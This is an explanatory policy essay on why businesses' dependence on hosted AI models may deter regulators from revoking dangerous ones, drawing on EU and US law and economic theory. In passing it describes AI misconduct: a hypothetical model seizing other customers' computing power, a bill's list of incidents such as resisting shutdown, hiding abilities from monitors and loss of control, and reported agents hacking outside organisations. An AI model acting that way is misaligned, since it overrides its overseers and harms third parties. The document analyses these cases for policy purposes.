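# Downstream dependence as a barrier to revoking widely used AI models

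## How a model reaches thousands of products, and what revoking it means

Downstream dependence, in the debate over AI regulation, is the reliance of businesses on an AI model that another company, the developer, trains and controls. A software firm may use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic to answer its customers' questions, or a bank may use one to check its code. Neither firm owns the model, and neither can keep it running if the developer turns it off. Governments have begun to acquire legal powers to order developers to turn off models that turn out to be dangerous. But by the time a regulator wants to act, thousands of businesses may have built products on the model, and switching it off would hurt them and their customers as well as the developer at fault. A regulator facing that prospect might leave the model running, in which case the legal power is of little use. How serious the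 problem is depends on how businesses get access to a model and what a government can order.

### How a call works

A large language model consists of a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the software that runs them. The leading American developers mostly keep the weights of their best models on servers they own or rent, and sell access instead of copies.

A downstream business is a company whose product or internal work uses a developer's model. It usually reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), an internet address that accepts requests in a fixed format. The business opens an account and receives a secret key, and its programmers write code that sends a request, or call, containing the key, the model's name and the text to process. The developer's servers check the key, run the model on the text (a step known as inference) and return the answer,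 often within a few seconds. The business's own software then uses the answer, for example by showing it to a customer.

Several companies can stand between a model and the person using it. Suppose an insurer buys a claims assistant from a software vendor. The vendor calls a model through a cloud provider, which runs it under an agreement with the developer. The insurer then depends on a developer it has never dealt with. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, lists the messaging service Slack and Khan Academy's tutoring program Khanmigo among the applications built on other companies' models. According to the report, a developer can identify its paying customers fairly easily, but the people who use those customers' applications are harder to trace.

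When the developer stops serving a model, every call that names it fails for all customers at once, because they all rely on the same supplier. Customers can't prevent this in their own code, but they can include instructions for a failed call, such as trying a different model or handing the task to a person. Without such instructions, the feature stops working, or the whole product does if the model was most of the product. Where a cloud provider holds its own copy of the weights, the developer needs that provider's cooperation to turn the model off. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to make sure beforehand that these partners have adopted the same procedures.

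None of this works for published weights that people have already downloaded. Each copy runs on its owner's hardware without a key or any call to the developer. A government could order the developer to take down the download page, or forbid cloud companies to host the model for others, but existing private copies would keep running. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their framework (their examples in 2023 were BLOOM and Llama-2) because the restrictions they discuss are "largely unenforceable" for them. A shutdown order is therefore little threat to a business that runs its own copy, since a regulator has little power to stop it. Dependence is a barrier only where revocation is technically possible, which in practice means hosted models.

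### Retirement, suspension and revocation

When a business's calls to a model start failing, the reason determines how much warning the business had, whether the model will come back, and what else from the same developer remains available.

- Retirement is a developer's planned, permanent withdrawal of a model, usually with a notice period between the announcement and the shutdown. In July 2023, for instance, OpenAI announced that it would shut down text-davinci-003 and other older models in January 2024, and it named replacements.
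- Suspension is a temporary halt to access, which a government may order or a developer may choose. The halt to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-known case. The sponsors of a later bill complained, in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), that the US Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to bring it about.
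- Revocation of a model is a government's withdrawal of permission to offer that model. So far the example is a legal power rather than an event: under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model.
- Revocation of a developer's licence takes away permission to operate as a developer at all. Neither the EU nor the United States makes developers of general-purpose models hold a licence, so the example has to come from another industry. In Britain the energy regulator, Ofgem, revokes the licences of household energy suppliers that become insolvent.

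If a government revokes one model, the developer's other models stay available, and many customers could switch to one of them by changing the model name in their requests and checking that their product still works. If it revokes the developer's licence, the other models and older versions become unavailable too, and every customer has to find another company. Licence revocation is therefore harsher on downstream businesses, even though it targets the developer. During a suspension, a customer that does not know whether the halt will last three days or three months cannot tell whether to rebuild its product or wait.

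### Measures short of shutdown

Developers have gentler options than turning a model off. O'Brien and colleagues, who took their approach from the way cybersecurity teams respond to incidents, use the term "deployment corrections" for the restrictions that a developer can place on a model already in use. They sort them into five kinds:

1. Restrictions on users. The developer blocks particular people or groups, or keeps a list of approved customers who retain access when everyone else loses it.
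2. Limits on frequency. The developer caps how many requests the model will take in an hour, how many people may use it, or how many applications anyone may build on it.
3. Limits on capabilities and features. The developer might shorten the text that the model can take in at once, filter out dangerous outputs such as malware, stop customers from fine-tuning the model (training it further for their own purposes), or try to train a specific ability out of it.
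4. Restrictions on use. The developer bars high-stakes applications, offers only a narrower version of the model, or cuts it off from tools such as web browsing.
5. Shutdown. This runs from taking the model off the market, sometimes with earlier versions, to cutting the power to its servers or destroying it outright. It can also include a ban on re-release until independent reviewers approve.

A developer can combine these. The authors wanted a graded set partly because customers' products depend on the model, and a company has less reason to hesitate if it can restrict the model without breaking them.

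A list of approved customers lets a developer restrict a model without disrupting safety-critical services. In one of the report's invented scenarios, journalists discover that political operatives are using agents built on a model to destabilise a small country. The developer slows most customers' use of the model by cutting the number of prompts they can send per hour, but leaves service unchanged for approved, safety-critical customers, such as emergency services and energy companies.

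Two other scenarios go less smoothly. In one, attackers get past a model's filters and extract instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The developer considers keeping approved customers online but decides against it because the attackers could break into those customers' accounts. In the other, a user gives a model the goal of developing a universal antiviral drug, and the model intercepts other customers' requests to gain more computing power for the job. The developer shuts it down and will not replace it with an earlier model until it knows whether the earlier ones could do the same. These are thought experiments, so they are not evidence of how often such trouble would arise. They do illustrate that partial measures are not enough when the developer cannot separate safe users from dangerous ones, or when older versions may share the fault.

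The report also contains an early statement of the dependence problem, partly in footnotes. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output. Meta pulled Galactica, a language model for science, after three days because it generated false information. O'Brien and colleagues note that neither model had been available long enough for much to depend on it, and they worry that companies will grow less willing to pull a model once many applications rely on it. They expect the problem to worsen as more people adopt models and use them for more sensitive tasks. Customers, shareholders and possibly regulators would then press the developer to leave the model in place. A shutdown could break customers' applications and drive those customers to a competitor, and they warn that in some industries it could cause deaths or serious economic harm.

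Tay and Galactica are weak evidence because both were public demonstrations without paying customers. Their quick removal is consistent with the theory, but testing it requires a model that businesses depended on. The argument about timing seems stronger. People keep finding ways to get more out of a model after its release, for example by connecting it to other tools, so a dangerous ability may be discovered long after launch, when the model is already built into many other systems. The reasons for withdrawing a model and the disruption caused by withdrawing it can therefore grow over the same months.

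The paper recommends that developers reserve the right to make deployment corrections in their terms with customers and add exceptions to their service guarantees, so that they don't feel pressure to put a dangerous model back online merely to avoid breaching a contract. These terms would protect developers from customers' claims, but they would not keep the customers' products running. For that, the paper proposes backup systems, chiefly in safety-critical uses.

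### The European power to withdraw a model

O'Brien and colleagues wrote mainly about decisions that a developer makes for itself. In the European Union, a public authority can now push for the same decisions. Under *Article 93* of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the European Commission may make requests of companies that provide general-purpose models (models that can do many different kinds of task). "Where necessary and appropriate", it may ask a provider to comply with its duties under the Act, to reduce a serious risk identified in an evaluation, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model".

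The Act defines withdrawal and recall separately, and it defines them for AI systems rather than for models. Withdrawal keeps a system in the supply chain from being offered on the market. Recall is meant to get a system back from the businesses that already have it, or to disable it. It is not obvious how the distinction applies to a hosted model, which customers use without possessing.

A request from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, is backed by the threat of a fine. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes three escalating powers. The Office can demand documents under Article 91 and evaluate a model under Article 92, with access to source code if necessary. Under Article 93, it can request further measures, the most extreme being withdrawal or recall. The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide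 annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts 3 percent at more than 9 billion euros.

Before things get that far, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the company. If the company offers commitments that deal with the risk, the European Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Commission describes informal technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice" and keeps its formal powers for cases where talking is not enough. This suits a regulator that fears disruption, since a binding promise to fix a model leaves every downstream product running. It may also suit a developer that would rather negotiate than withdraw its model.

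Article 93 does not require anyone to warn downstream businesses or weigh their losses, though the phrase "necessary and appropriate" allows those losses to be considered.

The power has applied since 2 August 2026, and the consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to the article. The Commission does not appear to have used it yet, but it has used the milder powers. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August. On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considered the remark new because it was tied to actual incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement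 test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that by October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test.

Staff shortages may limit the Commission's ability to recall a model as much as the law does. Christoph wrote in May that the unit overseeing the riskiest models is small and that the supply of qualified outside evaluators is even smaller. If the Commission struggles to evaluate a model, it will also have trouble justifying a recall when many European companies use that model.

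### The American bill

The United States has no comparable statute, so the Commerce Department used export law instead. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill to create a dedicated power on 23 July 2026. The draft text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), dated 13 July, sets two thresholds. The computing power used to develop the system must have cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. The company must also offer the system to others through an API or something similar, and it and its affiliates must have earned at least $500 million in gross revenue from the system in the previous calendar year.

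Read literally, the revenue threshold excludes a model in its first calendar year on the market, however dangerous it is, because there is no previous year's revenue to count. The government's power would begin at about the point where many businesses have come to rely on the model. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days and then every year, and could use those updates to close the gap. The definition also covers companies that operate "a system that incorporates such technology", so a very large downstream business could itself have to maintain an off switch.

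Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop inference, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order any of these steps on finding that a "covered incident" has taken place, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. Four kinds of event count, and only outside structured testing:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
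- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, meaning that the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The list does not include alarming ability, so Fable 5, which the sponsors cite for its hacking skills, would not seem to qualify. Their other example also fits poorly. An agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began inside a structured test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The timing may explain the mismatch, since Virtualization Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced*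 (2026) notes that the draft predates Hugging Face's first public disclosure of the intrusion by three days.

An order would take effect quickly. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't answer within five days. A federal appeals court could review the order afterwards. A company that defied the order could have to pay up to $20 million a day, about fifteen times the system's daily revenue if the company is exactly at the revenue threshold.

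The bill mentions downstream businesses in three places. One requires a company under an order to notify each operator or user, "to the extent practicable", of the order and how much it might affect them. Because this notice comes after the order, it is more useful for explaining an outage than for preparing for one, and it may never reach people who use the model through someone else's product.

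The other two provisions concern the rules that the Secretary would write in advance. The Secretary must consider requiring a "graduated deployment-corrections framework", a set of measures that match the severity of the risk, from throttling up to shutdown. One measure is moving an operation that depends on the system "to a backup system or an earlier version". The Secretary must also consider the risk that such measures could disrupt critical infrastructure. O'Brien and colleagues used the term "deployment corrections" in 2023, and several of the bill's measures match theirs. The bill cites no source, but it seems very likely that its drafters borrowed from their work.

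These provisions are weaker than they look. The Secretary must consider backups but may decide not to require any. Neither consideration binds the Secretary in an emergency, when the order need only be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A Secretary would surely still think about hospitals and payment systems before signing. But the bill would not guarantee that anyone had prepared a substitute by then, and having one ready would make the order easier to sign.

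In late November 2026 the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu told Bloomberg Government on 9 November that the bill could pass before the Congress ends in January. If it does not, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November.

The instruction about critical infrastructure has a precedent in California. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully, and to take into account the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill left developers to weigh that risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*, reported in October on a newer proposal from Anthropic, which wants California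 to be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk. American judges ordinarily consider the public interest before they grant an injunction, so under such a law they could consider the losses of downstream businesses even if the statute never mentioned them.

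## The argument that dependence makes revocation an empty threat

A developer that expects a court or regulator to spare its model for the sake of downstream businesses has little reason to fear revocation. The argument has four premises:

1. Use spreads. Thousands of businesses build products and internal work on a few models.
2. The cost of a sudden withdrawal grows with the number of those businesses and with their switching time, the days that each needs to restore its product on a substitute.
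3. When a model turns out to be dangerous, the regulator weighs that cost against the danger. If the cost is high enough, the model stays.
4. The developer foresees this. It takes less care than it would if it believed the threat, and it gains by deepening its customers' dependence.

If all four premises hold, revocation is an empty threat against the developers whose models the economy depends on most. Revocation is credible only if the regulator would still choose to use it despite the disruption. Only the last premise concerns the developer's conduct. A regulator might also be reluctant to revoke the model of a developer that had taken every reasonable precaution. The harm would then continue, but nobody would have exploited the regulator's reluctance.

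Few people would dispute that many applications can come to depend on the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by an international group of experts, says that a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, so a fault in one model can spread to every application that relies on it. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a paper on operational resilience in Britain, adds that firms can each make a reasonable choice of supplier and still all be exposed to the same failure. But wide use alone does not make revocation an empty threat, because withdrawing a model would do almost no harm to a business that could switch to another in an afternoon.

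### Why a sensible regulator might back down

This argument applies even to a strong and honest regulator. Economists call the regulator's problem time inconsistency, which means that the best policy to announce is no longer the best one to carry out after people have acted on their expectations. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) illustrates it with a flood plain. Suppose society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses exist, it is worth paying for levees to protect them. People would live elsewhere if they knew that the government would never build levees. But they know that it will protect them once enough of them have moved in. Unless a law forbids building houses on the flood plain, they build them, and army engineers then build the levees.

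A developer that sells access to a risky model and the businesses that build on it are in the same position as those householders, and leaving the model in service corresponds to the levee.

The government in the example is not short-sighted. As Kydland and Prescott emphasise, the policymaker may take the entire future into account at every date and still end up with the worse outcome, because it can no longer influence what people did earlier. In their two-period version, society's welfare S depends on people's decisions in each period, x₁ and x₂, and on the government's policies, π₁ and π₂. People choose x₁ partly on the basis of the policy they expect later. When the second period arrives, the government picks the π₂ that maximises S with x₁ already fixed. It therefore leaves out a term that belongs in the best overall plan:

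(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on S, both directly and through x₂)

The later choice matches the best plan only if this product is zero. For AI, π₂ is the decision whether to revoke and x₁ is the care the developer took years earlier. The product is zero if developers ignore the prospect of revocation, or if extra care would bring no benefit. It would also be zero if fines and lawsuits already made developers as careful as they could usefully be. In any of these cases, a regulator loses nothing by waiting to decide until the question of revocation arises.

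Governments do keep some promises of this kind. Once an invention exists, society would gain by letting everyone copy it, yet hardly anyone thinks governments should cancel patents for that reason. Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government often does better to follow a rule than to do whatever looks best on each occasion. O'Brien and colleagues recommend something similar for developers' emergency plans. They suggest having software trigger some responses automatically and backing others with public commitments or penalties for companies that fail to follow their plans.

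Banking theory helps explain why the number of dependent businesses matters. *Too many to fail* (Acharya and Yorulmazer, 2007) describes two banks that each choose one of two industries to lend to. If one bank fails, the survivor can buy it and run it well. If both fail, the only buyers are outsiders who would run them badly, so the regulator may prefer a rescue. The banks anticipate this and may lend to the same industry so that, if they fail, they fail together. A promise never to rescue banks would discourage this, but the regulator would not want to keep it when both were in trouble.

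Something similar could happen with models. If a regulator withdraws one model, other developers can take over its customers. But if several models have the same fault, their customers may have no alternative, and the regulator has far more reason not to withdraw them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a shared fault is a real possibility, because models from different companies seem to process information in similar ways and may share vulnerabilities.

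In Acharya and Yorulmazer's model, small banks have more reason than large ones to copy other banks. A small bank has little chance of buying a large one that fails, and it is more likely to be rescued if the large bank is in trouble too. As evidence, Acharya and Yorulmazer cite research on American banks before the debt crisis of 1982–84, when regional banks followed 24 large ones in lending to less-developed countries. The equivalent in AI would be a small software company that picks the most popular model because no regulator would dare to turn it off. That motive seems far-fetched, since popular models are usually popular for their quality or price. But the regulator faces the same difficulty whatever the customers' reasons for choosing the model.

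*Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) models a situation closer to that of a downstream business. Moral hazard is the temptation to take more risk when somebody else will bear part of the cost. Banks in the model can hold liquid reserves or rely on short-term borrowing. Short-term borrowing lets them grow faster but leaves them short of money in a crisis. The central bank can help by cutting interest rates, which helps every bank that needs to borrow but also distorts the rest of the economy. Much of this damage is the same however many banks the cut saves, so the central bank acts only when many are in trouble. A bank that takes the risk alone therefore gets no help. If almost all banks take it, help is nearly certain, and a prudent bank has given up profit unnecessarily.

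For a downstream business, the equivalent of liquid reserves is a tested substitute model, which costs money to maintain. If few other businesses have one, the regulator will probably leave the dangerous model running, so even unprepared businesses avoid disruption. If most have one, a shutdown becomes likely and the unprepared minority suffers. The same market could therefore end up with nearly every business prepared or almost none. The incentive to go unprepared is weaker than in banking, because a substitute is also useful during ordinary outages and when a developer retires a model.

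In Farhi and Tirole's basic model, splitting large banks into small ones does not solve the problem, because the small ones would take the same risks together. Requiring banks to hold enough reserves does, because they can then survive the crisis by themselves and everyone knows that the central bank has no reason to intervene. If regulation is expensive, Farhi and Tirole would start with the institutions that the authorities would be most tempted to rescue. Chari and Kehoe (2013), in *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, start from a similar tension. A government that could commit itself would do best to leave private contracts alone, but without that ability it would abandon the policy when firms got into trouble.

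The comparison with banks is imperfect because letting a developer keep a dangerous model running may be easier than bailing out a bank. A bailout usually costs public money, and somebody has to approve it. A regulator that leaves a model running spends nothing, and the people at risk may never learn that it considered revocation.

### When revoking costs less than doing nothing

A simple model shows when a regulator would be better off backing down. Its figures are invented and only illustrate how the quantities interact.

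Suppose N businesses depend on a dangerous model. Each loses c dollars for every day that its product is down, and each needs t days to switch. The model does expected harm of h dollars a day, which means the size of the possible damage multiplied by its probability. If nobody intervenes, businesses will go on using the model for another R days. The regulator can do one of the following:

- Withdraw the model immediately. The harm stops, but every business is down until it has switched. The cost is N·c·t.
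- Give t days' notice. Businesses switch before the shutdown and lose nothing, but the harm continues in the meantime. The cost is h·t.
- Never revoke. Nobody's product breaks, and the harm continues for as long as people use the model. The cost is h·R.

The formula for notice assumes that businesses start preparing when they hear of the revocation and finish by the deadline. If they ignored the notice, delaying the revocation would cause harm without preventing the outage.

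Let the businesses together lose $20 million a day (N·c), and let R be 365 days.

| Expected harm per day (h) | Switching time (t) | Immediate withdrawal | Notice of t days | Never revoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5m | 40 days | $800m | $200m | $1,825m |
| $5m | 120 days | $2,400m | $600m | $1,825m |
| $50m | 120 days | $2,400m | $6,000m | $18,250m |

With a switching time of 40 days, immediate withdrawal costs less than half as much as never revoking, so the threat is credible even if the regulator has no time to give notice. The two options cost the same when the switching time is h·R/(N·c), or about 91 days. At 120 days, immediate withdrawal costs $575 million more than never revoking, so a regulator with only those two options would not revoke the model. But giving 120 days' notice costs only $600 million, a third of the cost of never revoking. When the harm is ten times greater, immediate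 withdrawal is much better than either giving notice or never revoking, although it disrupts businesses just as much as before.

Each day of notice adds h in harm and saves N·c in disruption, so notice costs less than immediate withdrawal whenever h is below N·c, here $20 million a day, however long switching takes. Notice also costs less than never revoking, unless switching would take longer than businesses would otherwise have kept using the model. Under these assumptions, a regulator that can give effective notice should leave a dangerous model in place only in that case. The problem is therefore much narrower than the four premises suggest, but a great deal depends on whether notice works.

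The model leaves out several factors that could make a regulator less willing to revoke. Losses may grow as an outage continues, since a small company might survive a week without its product but go bankrupt in the second month. Some losses, such as deaths in a hospital, are hard to value in money. A regulator may also give disruption extra weight because the outage is visible, certain and caused by the regulator, while the harm might never happen and people may blame the developer if it does. In the 40-day case, a regulator that could not give notice would back down if it counted each dollar of disruption as equal to more than about $2.28 of expected harm.

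The same figures can illustrate time inconsistency in the 120-day case if notice is impossible. A developer that expects forbearance might have a 20 percent chance of releasing a dangerous model. If it expected certain revocation, it might take enough care to reduce the chance to 5 percent. Before any release, the expected cost of a lenient policy is then 20 percent of $1,825 million, or $365 million, and the expected cost of a strict policy is 5 percent of $2,400 million, or $120 million. The strict policy is better by $245 million, minus the cost of the extra care. Yet once a dangerous model is in use, leniency is cheaper by $575 million. A regulator that backs down chooses the cheaper option at that point, but if developers expected it to, they took less care and were more likely to release a dangerous model.

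### When harm grows with use

Revoking a model with more customers causes more disruption, but leaving it available may also cause more harm. The premise about disruption considers only the first effect.

Suppose each business that uses the model adds k dollars of expected harm a day, so that h equals N·k. Immediate withdrawal then costs N·c·t and never revoking costs N·k·R. Both costs are proportional to N, so the number of customers doesn't affect which is larger. If that number doubles in the 120-day case, both costs double, to $4,800 million for immediate withdrawal and $3,650 million for never revoking. The regulator's choice is the same as before, so wider use has not made revocation less credible.

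Whether this happens depends on the kind of danger. A model that gives bad medical advice, or wrongly rejects loan applicants, does more harm as more clinics and banks adopt it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes spreading faults of this kind. But one malicious user is enough to cause harm with a model that can explain how to make a pathogen, so another ten thousand shops and insurers using it would add a great deal of disruption if it were withdrawn but hardly any danger. If the number of customers quadruples while the harm stays at $5 million a day, the break-even switching time falls from 91 days to 23. Immediate withdrawal in the 40-day case then costs $3,200 million, and the regulator without notice would rather do nothing.

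The premise is therefore most convincing for dangers that come from a few users or from the model itself, and least convincing for ordinary faults in ordinary products. This is uncomfortable because laws on shutting down models mostly concern rare, severe events. But the harm from such events may also be so large that disruption hardly matters by comparison, as in the table's last row.

### Filters, fines and audits

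A regulator usually has options between a full shutdown and doing nothing. It may be able to get the developer to restrict the model in one of the ways that O'Brien and colleagues list. Suppose that a filter removes four-fifths of the harm in the 120-day case and costs customers $0.5 million a day in refused requests. Together with the remaining harm, that comes to $1.5 million a day, or about $548 million over a year, slightly less than the cost of giving 120 days' notice without a filter. If the regulator instead demanded the filter at once and shut the model down after 120 days, the total would be $180 million. A good partial measure can thus make revocation more credible, because it reduces the harm during the notice period. It might also lead the regulator to stop at the filter, which would be a mistake if attackers later found a way around it.

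Fines cause no outage. They cannot immediately stop a model from doing harm, but they can give its developer a reason to be careful beforehand. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models how such penalties interact with dependence. A vendor decides how much effort to put into reducing harm and how open to be to inspection, and a business customer then decides how closely to monitor the product. If harm occurs, the regulator penalises the vendor only when there is evidence to act on.

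Monitoring helps a customer only if the customer can act on what it finds, such as by demanding compensation or leaving. The harder it is to switch vendors, the less the customer can do. Burnat and Davidson represent this by dividing the customer's ability to recover its losses by 1 + s, where s is the switching cost. A locked-in customer monitors less, so less evidence reaches the regulator and the vendor makes less effort to prevent harm. The vendor is only as open as its customers' purchasing rules require. In the worked example, the probability of harm is 0.6 if the vendor does nothing. The vendor's efforts lower this to 0.37 when the switching cost is high (s = 9) and to 0.27 when it is low (s = 1).

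This supports the premise that dependence makes developers less careful, though for a different reason. The regulator in Burnat and Davidson's model is always willing to impose a penalty but has too little evidence, because locked-in customers have stopped looking for it. A developer could therefore become careless even if everyone believed that the regulator would revoke its AI model.

Independent audits supply evidence that neither the vendor nor its customer controls. In the model, strong enough audits make the vendor take full care, however high the switching cost. Liability for harm also increases care, because it does not depend on that evidence. A regulator afraid to revoke an AI model could still use either. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates from real companies. The model also has only one vendor and one period, so it cannot show the effects of competition or reputation.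 The paper acknowledges that an audit that only looks rigorous would achieve little.

Penalties are also limited by the developer's ability to pay. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a sudden liability of about $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could. Based on their 2025 finances, most of the startups probably could not, and OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors who had just seen the company cause a disaster. These companies are growing fast, so those figures are out of date, but they could still be unable to pay for damage far above $20 billion. A fine large enough to bankrupt a developer could also take its models offline, so a regulator that was afraid to revoke a model would also be afraid to impose that fine.

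### What developers expect

The argument works even if developers are unsure whether the regulator will back down. Kydland and Prescott point out that policy only has to be partly predictable for expectations to matter. If a developer thinks the regulator is twice as likely to spare a model with a million users as one with a thousand, the developer has some reason to want more users.

However, a developer has stronger reasons to lock in its customers than avoiding revocation. Companies try to keep their customers with or without a regulator. Burnat and Davidson cite earlier economic theory in which firms first invest in winning customers and later profit from the difficulty of leaving. A developer that offers a convenient tool which works only with its own models may be thinking of next year's revenue, and protection from revocation could be a side effect it has never considered. Lock-in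 by itself is therefore poor evidence that developers are trying to become too important to shut down. The regulator faces the same problem whether or not the developer intended it, so a rule against deliberately seeking protection would miss most cases.

The claim that developers take less care is harder to assess. Dependence plausibly weakens their incentive to be careful, but it is unlikely to remove it, because developers also have to fear lawsuits, lost customers and stricter laws after a disaster. Trout notes that an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole industry's reputation. A developer that expects such a backlash would be unwise to rely on a regulator's leniency.

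### A regulator's reputation

A regulator that expects to deal with many developers has a reason to act even when doing so does harm. Farhi and Tirole consider a central bank that may be "tough" or "soft", and banks do not know which. A tough one never cuts interest rates to save them. If a soft one cuts rates, it reveals its type, and banks take more risks because they expect to be saved again. Even a soft central bank is therefore reluctant to cut rates.

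In the 120-day case without notice, immediate withdrawal costs $575 million more than doing nothing. A regulator would still revoke if it thought that a reputation for revoking was worth more than $575 million because it would make other developers more careful. This is a serious objection to the premise that a high enough cost makes the regulator back down, because the premise ignores how each decision affects later cases.

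Reputation may not be enough for the most widely used models, though. In Farhi and Tirole's account, reputation acts as a fixed cost of giving in, which does not grow with the size of the rescue. If the number of dependent businesses doubles and the harm does not, the extra cost of revoking rises from $575 million to $2,975 million, while the value of a reputation for toughness might hardly change. A regulator concerned about its reputation could then be strict with medium-sized developers and lenient with the largest.

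A regulator of AI also has to build a reputation for carrying out its threats before it has one to protect. It could begin by revoking a model that few businesses use, but developers would learn little from this about whether it would withdraw a popular one. They would learn much more from the first case involving a popular model, and a regulator that doubts it could go through with the revocation might prefer to avoid that case.

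### Shutdowns that come too easily

Gruetzemacher (2026) argues in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that officials are more likely to authorise emergency shutdowns when they know the damage will be manageable. This is the main case for reducing switching time, but reducing it could also lead regulators to shut models down too often.

In the cost model, immediate withdrawal beats doing nothing when h is greater than N·c·t/R. That threshold is about $2.2 million a day in expected harm if switching takes 40 days, but only about $0.27 million a day if it takes five. With the shorter switching time, a regulator would be right to act on an eighth of the risk, because the disruption would be an eighth as large. More frequent shutdowns are therefore not in themselves a sign of misuse.

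O'Brien and colleagues note that if developers' monitoring systems raise too many false alarms, staff stop treating alarms as emergencies, and automatic responses may turn off a model for no good reason. They recommend a low threshold for gentle measures such as filtering and a high one for shutdown, but add that a threshold set too high could be catastrophic. The same reasoning applies to a government that orders suspensions.

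Officials may also underestimate the harm a suspension does to others. A large bank with a tested substitute might lose an hour of work while a small company without one loses a month, and an average would hide the difference. Another risk is that a government might suspend a model because it dislikes the model's answers or wants to help a domestic competitor. The prospect of angry businesses now discourages such orders. Easier switching would weaken that restraint, so there is a case for also requiring the government to publish its evidence and a court to review the order quickly. These requirements would restrain governments better than the fear of an outage, which discourages justified shutdowns as much as unjustified ones.

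## How dependent downstream businesses are

Whether a regulator can withdraw a model without serious disruption depends heavily on how long businesses need to replace it. A company that makes ten million calls a day to sort incoming email can probably move to another cheap model in an afternoon. A law firm that makes a thousand calls a day to a model it has fine-tuned on its own contracts may need months, because the fine-tuned version stays on the developer's servers. Substitutability, meaning how quickly, cheaply and fully another model or method can take over the work, is therefore a better measure of dependence than the amount of use.

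### Dependence on a model, a developer or AI in general

A business can depend on one model, on one developer, or on AI models of any kind. For example, a software vendor might sell online shops a customer-service assistant that calls a single model to answer shoppers' questions, look up orders and issue refunds.

If a government revokes only that model, the disruption shows only how much the vendor depends on that one model, because the vendor can switch to another from the same developer and keep its account, its contract and most of its code. It still has to check that the replacement follows each shop's refund rules and may have to rewrite some of its instructions to the model, but the assistant could be back within days.

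If the government revokes the developer's licence, the vendor needs a contract with another company, code for a different request format, and perhaps the shops' permission to send their customers' data to someone new. Thousands of other businesses will be looking for a new supplier in the same week. These difficulties come from depending on one developer, so a vendor that already has a working product on a rival's model will hardly be affected.

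Neither revocation tests how much the shops depend on having any AI model at all. That test would require every adequate model to become unavailable, so that the shops had to put people back on the phones. A shop that dismissed its service staff two years ago might need months to hire and train replacements. A regulator could cause such a loss only by withdrawing several developers' models at once, for example over a shared fault.

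How easily a model can be replaced can also vary within a product. Almost any model can tell a shopper where a parcel is, but the vendor may trust only a few with refunds. If its current model were revoked, the vendor could restore answers about parcels on the first day and leave refunds to staff for a month, so a single switching time would not describe the whole product.

### How many businesses use AI

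About a fifth of American firms use AI. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share between 17 and 20 percent from December 2025 to May 2026. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, using the same survey, found just over 21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, TechInformed reported. Large firms are more likely to use AI than small ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18 percent of firms used AI in some business function around the end of 2025, and that these firms accounted for 32 percent of employment.

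Comparisons with earlier years are unreliable because the Census Bureau changed its question. Until November 2025 it asked about AI in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

Surveys of workers give higher numbers. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the 18 percent figure for firms with a survey in which about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work. The gap is partly because large firms employ more people, but some employees probably also use a chatbot that their employer doesn't know about and so can't arrange a substitute for.

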